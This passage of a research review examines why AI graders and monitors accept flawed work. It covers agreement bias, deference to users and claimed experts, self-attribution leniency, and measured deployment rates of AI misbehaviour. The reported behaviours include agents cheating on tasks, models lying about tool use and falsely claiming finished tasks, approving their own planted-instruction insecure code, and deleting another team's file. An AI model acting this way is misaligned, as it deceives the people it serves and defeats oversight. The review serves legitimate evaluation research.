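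Removing the reference doesn't always make a grader lenient. In a separate test with the models' reasoning turned off, Qwen3.5-27B over-scored by 1.5 points with the reference and marking scheme, and under-scored by 3.4 points without them. Qwen3.5-9B over-scored by 3.2 points with both and by 0.6 without them. Training the 9B model on similar flawed proofs cut its over-scoring with both from 3.2 points to 0.3, so its leniency was not permanent.

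A single reference solution can also take a different approach from the proof being graded. *RefGrader* (2025) points out that a grader with only that reference may be unable to award fair partial credit. A workflow with several reference solutions graded much better than a single reading of the proof.

Evaluators do not always follow the reference, either. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced official answers with different ones and told graders to mark against the replacements. Accuracy fell when the replacement contradicted the grader's own belief, but was almost the same as with the original reference when the replacement matched that belief. The graders could evidently do the task, but they relied on their own knowledge over the reference. A grader could therefore accept a mistaken answer if it shares the mistake, even when it is given the right answer.

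### Missing evidence

An evaluator can't detect some flaws without seeing the material the work was based on. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a chatbot that received three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house. It replied that the passages didn't give enough information to tell what the cost would be. A grader that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three runs. Once it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

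Kumar and colleagues compared three graders whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. On a benchmark of factual claims, they measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of sound items that the grader doesn't flag. Guessing scores 0.5. The graders scored 0.57 to 0.59 without the source material and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. Showing such a grader the source is apparently the cheapest way to improve it.

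But missing evidence doesn't reliably make evaluators lenient. In another test, a system revised its answers using feedback from a grader that hadn't seen the instructions the answers had to follow. The grader evidently reported faults that weren't there, because the share of instructions the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. When the system was told to revise without feedback, the share rose from 84% to 87%.

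The wrong kind of extra evidence can also cause false alarms. On news summaries, showing a good reference summary alongside the original article undid 82% of the precision gained from the article. An article can have many acceptable summaries, so a summary can differ from the reference without being wrong. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer.

### Agreement bias

An evaluator sometimes accepts a failure even when it has both the evidence and knowledge of what good work looks like. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) calls this agreement bias. The study used multimodal models, which read both text and images, to grade about 1,300 agent runs on websites and desktop computers. The benchmarks' own scripts, which the researchers had partly corrected, determined whether each run had succeeded.

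The study covered more than 13 model families. In the main comparison, every model's miss rate was higher than its false alarm rate. Miss rates ranged from 22% for GPT-5 to 66% for Gemini 2.5 Lite, and false alarm rates from 4% to 20%. The graders saw screenshots and actions but none of the agents' commentary, so reliance on an agent's account of its work, which Sun and colleagues blamed for leniency, can't be the whole explanation.

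The grader called about 70% of runs successful on average across 28 templates for the scoring instructions, while the scripts counted 57%. Some templates reordered the criteria or reworded the labels. The gap was slightly larger when the grader could choose only "success" or "failure" than when it could also choose "partial success".

More computation during grading helped little. On the web tasks, recall was 47% when the grader wrote out its reasoning, 48% when it took a majority vote over several attempts, and 55% when it used a longer built-in thinking phase. Voting fails here because if a model accepts a particular failed run six times out of ten, a vote over many attempts will almost always accept it. Longer reasoning failed in many cases because the model used it to justify the agent's actions.

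The remedy that worked better has two steps. The model first sees the task and the starting screen, and describes what a successful run would involve. It then judges the actual run using that description. If the task is to buy the cheapest phone case of a certain kind, the description might include sorting or comparing prices. The model can then notice that the agent simply bought the first result.

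This raised recall by 25 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, which was the largest gain. The average over the 14 model settings was about 15 points, and false alarm rates rose by about three. Under the bell-curve model from the first section, these rates imply the following changes:

| Grader | Miss rate | False alarm rate | d′ (separation) | c (lean towards accepting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60% → 35% | 4% → 8% | 1.5 → 1.8 | 1.0 → 0.5 |
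| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 66% → 49% | 4% → 10% | 1.3 → 1.3 | 1.1 → 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% → 24% | 6% → 12% | 1.7 → 1.9 | 0.7 → 0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22% → 13% | 14% → 15% | 1.9 → 2.2 | 0.2 → 0.0 |

Most of these graders got somewhat better at telling success from failure, but much of the improvement came from a lower threshold for calling a run a failure. For Gemini 2.5 Lite, essentially all of it did. Some of the extra false alarms may not be mistakes, since the scripts sometimes passed an agent that had bought the right product by luck.

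The better verdicts helped an agent succeed more often on the web tasks. It succeeded 45% of the time alone, 46% with feedback from an ordinary grader, and 54% with feedback from the two-step grader.

*Do Before You Judge* (2025) used a similar method for ordinary questions, asking the grader to answer the question before grading someone else's answer. This helped graders catch many more wrong answers when their own answer was right, but made them do worse when it was wrong, because they used their own mistake as the reference. Together with the result for agent runs, this suggests that many misses happen because an evaluator doesn't use knowledge it has.

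Ospanov and colleagues also got good results by making graders consider alternatives. They asked a model to argue for every possible grade from 0 to 7, and then to judge those arguments. Over-scoring fell from 2.2 points to 0.2 for Kimi K2.5 and from 1.4 to 0.3 for Gemini 3 Pro, but Qwen3.5-27B became too strict by about one point.

None of this shows what causes agreement bias. Andrade and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences teaches models to confuse what is true with what people like to hear, but they didn't compare models with and without such training.

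### Examples in the prompt

Developers often include a few marked examples in an evaluator's prompt, and the verdicts in those examples can shift its threshold for accepting an answer. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had Llama 3.1 8B mark answers to questions about videos. The prompt included four examples, each with a "yes" or "no" verdict, and the researchers varied the mix of verdicts while keeping the answers to be marked the same.

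Two people labelled 200 answers from each of two datasets, and another AI model settled their disagreements. Under the final labels, 56.5% of the answers from the first dataset, NExT-QA, were accepted.

| Verdicts in the examples | Answers accepted | Miss rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 38% | 27% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 yes, 2 no (first set) | 55.5% | 46% | 37% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
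| 2 yes, 2 no (second set) | 55.0% | 38% | 32% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 76% | 6% | 0.8 | 1.1 |

When most of the examples were "yes", the grader's acceptance rate rose to almost 30 points above the human rate on the first dataset and about 20 points above it on the second. The grader remained about as poor at separating good answers from bad, but its threshold for accepting an answer became much lower. An equal skew towards "no" had almost no effect.

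Ahmad and colleagues explain this one-sided result by saying that the grader already leaned towards accepting. Mostly "yes" examples would reinforce that lean, while mostly "no" examples would first have to cancel it. The data only weakly support this explanation. With balanced examples, the grader accepted about as many answers as the humans did, and its miss rate was only modestly above its false alarm rate.

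The experiment is also small. Only one set of examples leaned towards "yes", and it contained a different mix of question types from the others. A simpler version with a single example gave a similar result, with "yes" examples producing scores 5 to 7 points higher than "no" examples. But all the results come from one small model, and a prompt with four "no" examples might still have made it stricter. People tend to pick examples of good work, so a developer's carelessly assembled prompt is more likely to lean towards "yes".

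### Surface cues

An evaluator can also respond to features that merely tend to accompany good work. Chatbots usually apologise when they refuse a harmful request, so an evaluator can take an apology as a sign of safety even when harmful text follows it. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 models from the GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 era for this weakness in *Safer or Luckier?*.

In one test, models compared an answer with the same answer with an apology added at the start, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version 97 percentage points more often than the original. The margin was 83 points for GPT-4o and 67 for Claude 3 Haiku. Command R preferred the original by 49 points, and Command R Plus was nearly unaffected.

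The effect was much smaller when the two answers came from different models and really differed. Adding an apology to one model's answers changed its win rate by at most 15 points, while changing which answer came first shifted the result by up to 29 points. Most models rated answers with fake citations as slightly less safe, and longer wording had little effect. Panels of several models were more robust than single models, but apologies still affected their judgments.

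These were comparisons between two answers, so they don't give a miss rate. A model could choose the apologetic version of a harmful answer over the other version and still flag both if asked about each separately.

Studies of newer models show that surface features can make evaluators either more lenient or more severe. Ma and colleagues examined proofs that their best grader, built on o3, had misgraded. It gave too much credit to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated techniques, even when their central claims were false. It was about equally likely to give too little credit, for example by demanding justification for trivial steps. In the 2026 restaurant experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, a more elaborate account of checking made evaluators flag sound recommendations more often. Surface cues may therefore explain which flaws get through better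 than they explain why evaluators lean towards accepting overall.

### Rarity itself

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported this low-prevalence effect in 2005 in visual search experiments, using a task similar to checking luggage X-rays for weapons. After hundreds of harmless bags, a screener comes to expect another one, and may stop searching sooner or want more evidence before raising an alarm.

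The same process can't occur in an evaluator that receives one item per call, because its context doesn't include earlier items and its weights don't change between calls. For a given prompt and item, its chance of missing a flaw is the same whether half of all items are flawed or one in ten thousand.

Rarity could still affect an evaluator through its context. A monitor that reads a long log sees many harmless steps before it reaches a dangerous one, and some systems grade items in batches. A prompt might also include a statement that failures are rare, or examples that are nearly all sound. The experiment by Ahmad and colleagues comes closest to this last case, but three "yes" verdicts out of four is far from a realistic base rate. A direct test would put the same flawed items into batches with different proportions of sound ones and compare the miss rates.

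An evaluator's miss rate can also rise as the base rate of failure falls, even if the evaluator has no memory and has not changed. Failures often become rare because the agent has improved, so the remaining failures are those of a stronger model. Zhou and colleagues found that graders miss more of the errors that strong models make, and Andrade and colleagues found that agreement bias grows as agents become more capable relative to their graders. A miss rate measured on a test set full of a weak agent's obvious mistakes may therefore underestimate how often the evaluator misses the rare failures of a stronger replacement.

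## Is leniency a form of sycophancy?

Leniency is mostly not sycophancy, if sycophancy means giving a verdict that pleases or agrees with someone instead of the one the evidence supports. Evaluators do defer to users, authors and supposed experts, and some grade their own work leniently. But the graders in the previous two sections were often lenient when nobody had offered an opinion for them to agree with. Pressure can also make an evaluator fail sound work.

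### Four explanations for the same mistake

Suppose a coding agent reports that it has fixed a bug, the user writes "looks good to me", and an evaluator wrongly accepts the fix. The evaluator may be deferring to the user, or to the agent by taking its report at face value. If the evaluator and the agent are the same model, it may be favouring its own work. Or it may accept any work without an obvious fault, regardless of who wrote or approved it.

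These explanations predict different results when a researcher removes part of what the evaluator sees:

| Explanation | Without the user's opinion | Without the author's name | Without the agent's commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferring to the user | Verdicts stop following the user | No change | No change |
| Deferring to the author | No change | Less lenient, if the name carried weight | Less lenient |
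| Favouring its own work | No change | Less lenient, unless something else reveals the author | Less lenient only if the commentary revealed the author |
| Accepting by default | No change | No change | No change |

Deference also works in both directions. A user who dislikes sound work should cause false alarms, whereas accepting by default causes only misses.

A model's default answer can easily be mistaken for sycophancy. In *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) wanted to know when a language model would agree with clearly wrong human judgements. They first checked whether the model, a small version of Llama 2, could judge the texts itself, by asking it to label snippets of film reviews "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". It recognised every positive snippet but only 15% of the negative ones, which looks like sycophancy. But when the researchers swapped the labels,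 the model leaned towards "(B) Negative", because it favoured the letter B.

With the letters P and N instead, it correctly classified 96% of negative snippets and 75% of positive ones. If a negative review counts as the flaw, this change cut the miss rate from 85% to 4% and raised the false alarm rate from 0% to 25%. None of the prompts included a human opinion.

### Giving way under rebuttal

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) presented the same disagreement in two ways to isolate deference to a user. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers paired each answer with a conflicting one from another model. In the first version, a user replied with the other model's full reasoning. In the second, the model saw both answers side by side, without a user, and chose the one it judged better.

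The models abandoned a correct answer 31% of the time when they compared the answers side by side, and 45% of the time when the argument came from a user. GPT-4o mini was the exception, abandoning correct answers more often in the side-by-side version.

Shorter replies produced much larger differences. If a wrong challenge counts as the flaw, the averages across the models are:

| How the challenge arrives | Miss rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
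|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, no user | 31% | 44% | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| User gives full reasoning | 45% | 34% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| User gives only the answer, in formal wording | 16% | 68% | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| User says "The answer should be C" | 76% | 7% | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The models' ability to tell right from wrong (d′) hardly changed, but their threshold for acceptance (c) shifted a lot. A bare assertion made them accept nearly everything, right or wrong. Tone may not be the only reason, because only the formal version told the model to take its earlier analysis into account.

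*Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested whether models change their verdicts on chatbot responses when challenged, rather than whether they defend their own answers. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini chose the better of two responses on 100 prompts. They hardly ever changed their verdicts when the researchers repeated the question or neutrally asked them to reconsider, but they reversed 49% of them when a follow-up message argued for the response they had rejected. Messages claiming that outside experts disagreed had the strongest effect.

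A second test suggests that some of this apparent deference may be instability, with any challenge unsettling the verdict. The researchers chose which response to argue for without regard to the original verdict, so the message sometimes supported it. The judges still reversed 19.4% of their verdicts, but they ended up with the response the message argued for no more often than after a neutral request. They must therefore have moved away from that response about as often as towards it.

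The closest test of deference to an author comes from peer review. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), an AI referee criticised papers and then received a confident rebuttal that contained no new evidence. It raised its score for 81% of the papers and lowered none. An evaluator that lets the author reply is clearly open to such pressure. But most graders never receive a reply, and a higher score is a mistake only where the original criticism was right.

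The accounts that agents attach to their work put a milder form of the same pressure on evaluators, though in the restaurant experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, elaborate accounts made evaluators stricter.

### Going easy on its own work

A model may favour its own work because it rates that kind of work highly, or because the conversation presents the work as something it has just done. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested the second explanation by having models rate identical actions placed in different parts of a conversation. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message that opened a new conversation. In the "previous turn" version, the action appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked it for a rating. In the "same turn" version, the model produced the action and rated it in a single response.

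In the study, ten models rated code changes, actions on a computer and leaks of confidential email. On bug fixes, where tests showed which ones worked, AUROC fell from 0.99 in the baseline to 0.92 in the previous-turn version and 0.89 in the same-turn version. Under the bell-curve model, d′ fell from about 3.3 to 2.0 and 1.7. If a developer set the threshold to flag 5% of working fixes, the miss rate would rise from about 5% to 36% and 46%. Unlike a user's rebuttal, self-attribution made the evaluator worse at telling good work from bad.

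Khullar and colleagues also planted instructions in code comments to trick models into writing insecure code. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve the resulting code when it was presented as their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own previous action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

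Telling a model that it had written the code, or that another model had, typically changed its average rating by less than half a point out of 10. The leniency largely vanished when the researchers put another model's bug fix in the position of the evaluator's own message, with AUROC staying at 0.99. It apparently occurs only when the model wrote the work and the work appears in the model's own turn. Moving the work to a new conversation would therefore remove most of the leniency, while removing the author's name would do almost nothing.

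Ratings rose more for fixes that failed the tests than for fixes that passed, so they became worse at separating the two. The model's blind spots can't explain this, because the same model gave the same faulty code a low rating in a new conversation. Working fixes may have had less room to rise, since their ratings were already high. Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to people's tendency to stand by past decisions. If the comparison holds, ratings would rise most for bad work because good work doesn't need defending.

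A larger reasoning budget did not consistently improve Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of the security of its own code, so haste is an unlikely cause of its leniency. The researchers attribute the leniency to the way the conversation ties the model to its earlier action.

The effect isn't universal. When models rated the harmfulness of essays they hadn't written, seven of the ten became harsher on average if the essay was presented as their own. The tasks were also short and fairly artificial. Still, a developer who tests a self-checking agent on other models' work could greatly overestimate how well it will check its own.

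Models can favour their own work even when nothing in the conversation identifies it. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored its own answers on one benchmark 0.41 points higher than the average judge did, but scored every other model's answers lower than the average judge did. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports a broader preference for AI writing, with AI reviewers giving AI-written papers higher scores than matched human-written ones. For the 15 pairs with the largest gaps, human annotators preferred the human-written paper in 57% of judgements and the AI-written one in 33%. Choosing the most extreme pairs probably exaggerates the disagreement between AI reviewers and humans.

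### When deference makes an evaluator too strict

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether evaluators resist pressure when they have tools to check the facts. The researchers gave four judges an agent's full record and let them run code, query databases and open files. They then added a sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and was confident of the result. The claim always contradicted the verdict the judge had reached without it.

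In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the run. When the judge was told that an expert had found a failure, it still confirmed all 200 records, but it wrote that it deferred to the expert and failed the run.

Across all tasks, the false claim overturned 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts and 38% of Claude Opus 4.7's, with two open-weight models in between. Without the claim, Opus had been the most accurate of the four. On most tasks, a false claim of failure did more damage than a false claim of success:

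| Task | Sound work failed after a claim of failure | Flawed work passed after a claim of success |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Command line | 28% | 5% |
| Software bug fixes | 21% | 36% |

These percentages count only verdicts that were right without the claim. If evaluators were mainly inclined to approve, a claim of success should have had the larger effect. The wording may explain part of the difference. The claim of failure was only that some requirements were unmet, which one doubtful detail is enough to support, while the claim of success was that the work met all of them.

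In about 70% of the Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge investigated as usual, reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. Both Claude judges also yielded more often in the runs where they investigated longest, although harder cases may take longer and leave more room for doubt.

Deferring to an expert can be rational, because an expert's opinion is evidence. The same kind of claim also corrected some verdicts that the judges had got wrong. In a test with Sonnet 4.6, a one-line warning not to rely on earlier reviews cut the share of right verdicts that the claim overturned from 18% to 5%, but also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the claim corrected from 30% to 12%. Letting the expert's opinion outweigh 200 records that the judge has just counted is hard to defend, though.

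Naming a source mattered, but much of the effect remained without one. In a related test, Sonnet 4.6 marked which types of error failed runs contained. When a note said that a run contained all the listed types, Sonnet marked 80% of those it had previously left unmarked if the note came from a domain expert, 62% if the note had no source, and 38% if it came from another AI judge. Even a casual remark by someone who admitted to only skimming the run overturned about one in ten correct verdicts on whether an agent had succeeded.

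### Does training on human approval cause it?

Many developers train chatbots on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot may learn to agree. Andrade and colleagues suspect that this tendency to agree also explains why some graders accept failed work.

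Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such training would increase agreement with a user's false belief. In an idealised version of the training, each answer's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is the strength of the training. If every answer that agrees with the false belief earns Δ more reward than every answer that corrects it, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(βΔ). With βΔ = 0.5, a model that agreed 30% of the time would agree 41% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time would rise only to 1.6%. Training therefore does most damage where the model was already unsure.

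Experiments support parts of this account. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often score agreement above correction, and that behaviour shifted accordingly in every configuration they tried. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) followed up their work on Llama 2 by asking a chatbot to comment on poems after the user had said "I really like the poem", "I really dislike the poem" or nothing. They generated up to 32 comments each time and kept the one a reward model scored highest. The more comments they chose from, the more closely the feedback followed the user's taste. Penalising signs of sycophancy inside the reward model reversed the trend.

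JudgeBiasBench, a test of 12 biases, offers further evidence that evaluators reward flattery. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, started with pairs of answers that people had already ranked. An AI model rewrote the worse answer to agree with or flatter the user and removed any such language from the better one. On the 295 pairs that passed a check for unintended changes, the rewriting reversed 8.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct choices and 50.3% of those made by Auto-J 13B, an older model trained for grading. For seven reward models, the figure was between 10.5% and 20.5%.

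Some of those reversals are probably noise. Across all 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 right choices to wrong ones but also 291 wrong choices to right ones. The test also measures whether an evaluator prefers answers that flatter somebody else, which doesn't show that the evaluator itself is trying to please. This preference matters mostly because developers use these models to train others. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines the effect of such training by training models against grading rubrics for 20 benevolent-sounding values, which the researchers picked because they seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement.

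It is still conjecture that the tendency that makes chatbots agreeable also makes graders lenient. In the poem experiment, a sycophantic model becomes harsher when the user dislikes the poem, so the result doesn't show how the model would judge the poem if the user gave no opinion. The mathematics does extend to grading, because the same formula applies to any behaviour. Training would make a grader more lenient if the reward model scored "this is fine" above "this is wrong" for the same flawed work. Researchers could test this directly by measuring that difference in reward, and by comparing a model's miss and false alarm rates before and after preference training with no user opinion in the prompt.

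Even the link between preference training and ordinary sycophancy is in dispute. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy at successive stages of training, starting with models that have had no preference training. Its benchmarks cover users' rebuttals, opinions and personal situations, so they don't settle the question for graders either.

If approval training gave models a general habit of saying yes, the habit should also be fairly consistent. Yet GPT-5.2 is strict when judging computer-use runs, and *CyclicJudge* found Gemini 3 Flash the most lenient judge on one benchmark and among the harshest on another. Approval training might contribute to leniency, but the task and the prompt can evidently outweigh its effect.

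### How much leniency can sycophancy explain?

Sycophancy can explain little of the leniency in the studies that show leniency most clearly. Andrade and colleagues' graders were lenient even though they had no user opinion or agent commentary to defer to. Graders favouring their own work can't explain Jain and colleagues' results, because the graders often all accepted the same flawed comment, which only one of them had written.

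Sun and colleagues' study gives somewhat better support to the idea that evaluators defer to the agent. But removing the agent's reasoning slightly lowered accuracy, whereas it should have raised accuracy if false claims of success had been the main problem. Withholding the agent's commentary from an evaluator, as Anthropic does with its permission checker, may still be a sensible protection against an agent that argues persuasively.

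Sycophancy explains more when someone is pressing for a verdict. With the side-by-side version of Kim and Khashabi's test as the baseline, the user's involvement accounts for about a third of the correct answers that models gave up when a user argued the point, and three-fifths when a user simply asserted another answer. These figures come from multiple-choice questions and models from 2024 and 2025, so they are only a rough guide to graders that let users or authors argue back.

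## How common are flawed or unsafe outputs in deployment?

In ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI's graders flag between 2 and about 320 of every 100,000 replies, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. In tests that tempt agents to cheat, some models cheat in more than half of runs. Only the ChatGPT figures estimate base rates in deployment, and they apply only to the traffic and weeks that OpenAI sampled.

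### A base rate needs a stream and a unit

Suppose a coding agent works through 1,000 sessions of 20 turns each, where a turn is one reply to the user, and takes five actions per turn. In total, 100 of its actions are unsafe. They might each fall in a different session, or they might make up every action in a total of 20 turns spread across five sessions.

| Unit | Total | Base rate if spread out | Base rate if bunched |
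|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Turn | 20,000 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Session | 1,000 | 10% | 0.5% |

The base rate is therefore 0.1% for a monitor that checks every action, but could be anywhere from 0.5% to 10% for a grader that reviews whole sessions of the same work.

If flaws occur independently with probability p per turn, the share of n-turn conversations with at least one flaw is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A flaw that appears in 259 of 100,000 turns would appear in about 5% of 20-turn conversations. The true share is probably lower, because one misunderstanding can cause flaws in several turns of the same conversation.

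Reported cheating rates also depend on the denominator. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 hacking challenges and checked each run for cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Under the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, but cheated passes made up about 15% of all runs because most runs failed. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had reported cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. Those audits covered other models and runs, so the denominator explains only part of the gap.

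### Replaying real conversations

The most detailed published base rates come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI. To forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release, they took real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Graders built on GPT-5 Thinking checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share they flagged became the forecast. After the release, the same graders checked replies the new model had given to real users.

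The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, API use, and any conversation with an attached file, so its rates describe consumer chat.

This table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000:

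| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished a task it hadn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
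| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Support for extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The median of the 20 observed rates is about 25 per 100,000, or one reply in 4,000. The rates add up to 1.4% of replies, but the share of replies with at least one of these problems is lower if some replies had more than one. Four kinds of dishonesty make up over 70% of that sum: the first three rows of the table, and presenting uncertain information as certain.

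OpenAI's June 2026 summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. An error of that size would turn a true rate of 10 per 100,000 into a forecast of 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation method with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which reuse real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and cover nine kinds of disallowed content. Over three model releases, the rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of 27 comparisons. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those 13 changes (92%), and the existing tests predicted seven (54%). Across all 27 comparisons, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 20 and the existing tests in 16.

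Three of the 13 large changes concern extremism, and they exaggerate the gap. The existing tests produced no extremist replies from any of the models, so they predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong each time. Without extremism, the scores are nine and seven out of ten. The extremism rates are also uncertain, since GPT-5.2's rate amounts to about two replies in a sample of roughly 200,000.

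Reusing the previous model's rates was a harder baseline to beat. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat it, but the GPT-5.4 data didn't support this. The simulation's forecasts were closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. They were closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but an assumption of no change is bound to do badly in those categories, and nobody knows beforehand which ones they will be.

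The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the graders found 35.2, a 21-fold error. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's past conversations and had the same model generate the replies again. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any differences from the real rates had to come from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main fault was generating replies through different software from the live product, which they say they have since fixed.

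Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that keep changing. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a model judging which of two sessions was real picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. Once the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

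### How rare a flaw can the method find?

To forecast a known flaw, researchers only need to count it, but a new kind of flaw also has to appear often enough for them to notice it. Williams and colleagues assumed their audit would catch any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing even one, so they set the limit for each kind at a 0.5% chance of being missed.

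A flaw that occurs in one in 35,000 replies (0.00286%) would appear 20 times on average in a sample of about 700,000 replies. There is only about a 0.5% chance that it would appear fewer than ten times, so this is the lowest rate that can be reliably detected. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour above this rate.

The floor holds only if the audit catches every flaw that appears ten times. If the audit detected only 60% of cases and still needed ten detections to flag a flaw, the floor would rise to about 0.005%. The main evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that flaw was fairly common in the model.

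OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 to people who agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The rates of misbehavior in those replies differed from the real rates in deployment by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the researchers used recent private conversations. Ranking two models by their WildChat rates correctly predicted which would misbehave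 less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. About 95% of the WildChat estimates fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a flaw found in one reply in 500 from a flaw found in one in 50,000, but not to set a threshold. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so the sample contains little of the long, tool-based work in which agents fail.

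With 100,000 replies, a flaw must have a rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. That rate is close to the floor in the larger study, but it is a much weaker guarantee because an auditor could easily overlook a single case.

### Rates from tests built to provoke failure

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. The rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% (confidence interval 1.2% to 7.8%). *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the rates in more detail.

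These scores are useful for comparing models because every model is tested on the same Gray Swan scenarios. They aren't base rates, since a user's ordinary tasks may offer a chance to cheat more often, or much less often, than those scenarios do.

A provoked rate can't be turned into a base rate by dividing it by a fixed number, as OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 show:

| Disallowed content | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Failures in real use, per 100,000 replies |
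|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |

Violence appeared in the tests at over 1,200 times its rate in real conversations, and sexual content at about 60 times its rate. Violence was more common than sexual content in the tests but only one-eighth as common in real conversations. The two kinds of content that never appeared in the tests did appear in real conversations.

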